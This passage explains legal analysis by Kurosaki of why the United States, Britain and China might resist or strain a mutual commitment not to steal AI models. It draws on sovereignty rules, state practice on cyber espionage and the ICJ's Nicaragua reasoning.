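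### The leading state may not want to be bound

In the example, the leader has so little to gain from theft that it would easily keep the promise, but it might still refuse to sign. Kurosaki explains that the United States has avoided saying whether entering a foreign computer network without permission violates the other country's sovereignty. Britain has gone further and declined to accept that such a rule exists yet. A clear rule would restrict their own intelligence agencies. After hackers took the personal records of more than 21 million people from a US government office in 2015, a former director of the CIA and NSA called the theft "honorable espionage work".

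This freedom leaves American models with little protection in international law. Most Western governments recognise a violation only if an intrusion causes damage, stops a system working or interferes with government functions, but a stolen model keeps working normally for its owner. Without a violation, the victim has no clear right to countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful. France and the African Union take the stricter view that any unauthorised access by a state is unlawful, and Austria extends this to industrial espionage.

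A commitment not to steal AI models could be a compromise for Washington, because it would not require the United States to accept a general rule against stealing secrets. American officials might still fear that banning the theft of one kind of secret would lead to demands about others. Kurosaki expects the American position to change if Chinese hackers become as capable as American ones, because a country that is as exposed as its rival has more to gain from a rule.

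China has the opposite difficulty. It has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, while many experts regard it as one of the most active intruders into foreign networks. Kurosaki argues that such intrusions do not destroy the rule, citing the International Court of Justice's reasoning in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. Under that reasoning, a state weakens a rule by claiming a right to break it, but not by breaking it and denying having done so. A no-theft commitment could therefore survive some secret cheating, but it would be in more danger if either government openly declared that stealing AI models was ordinary intelligence work.
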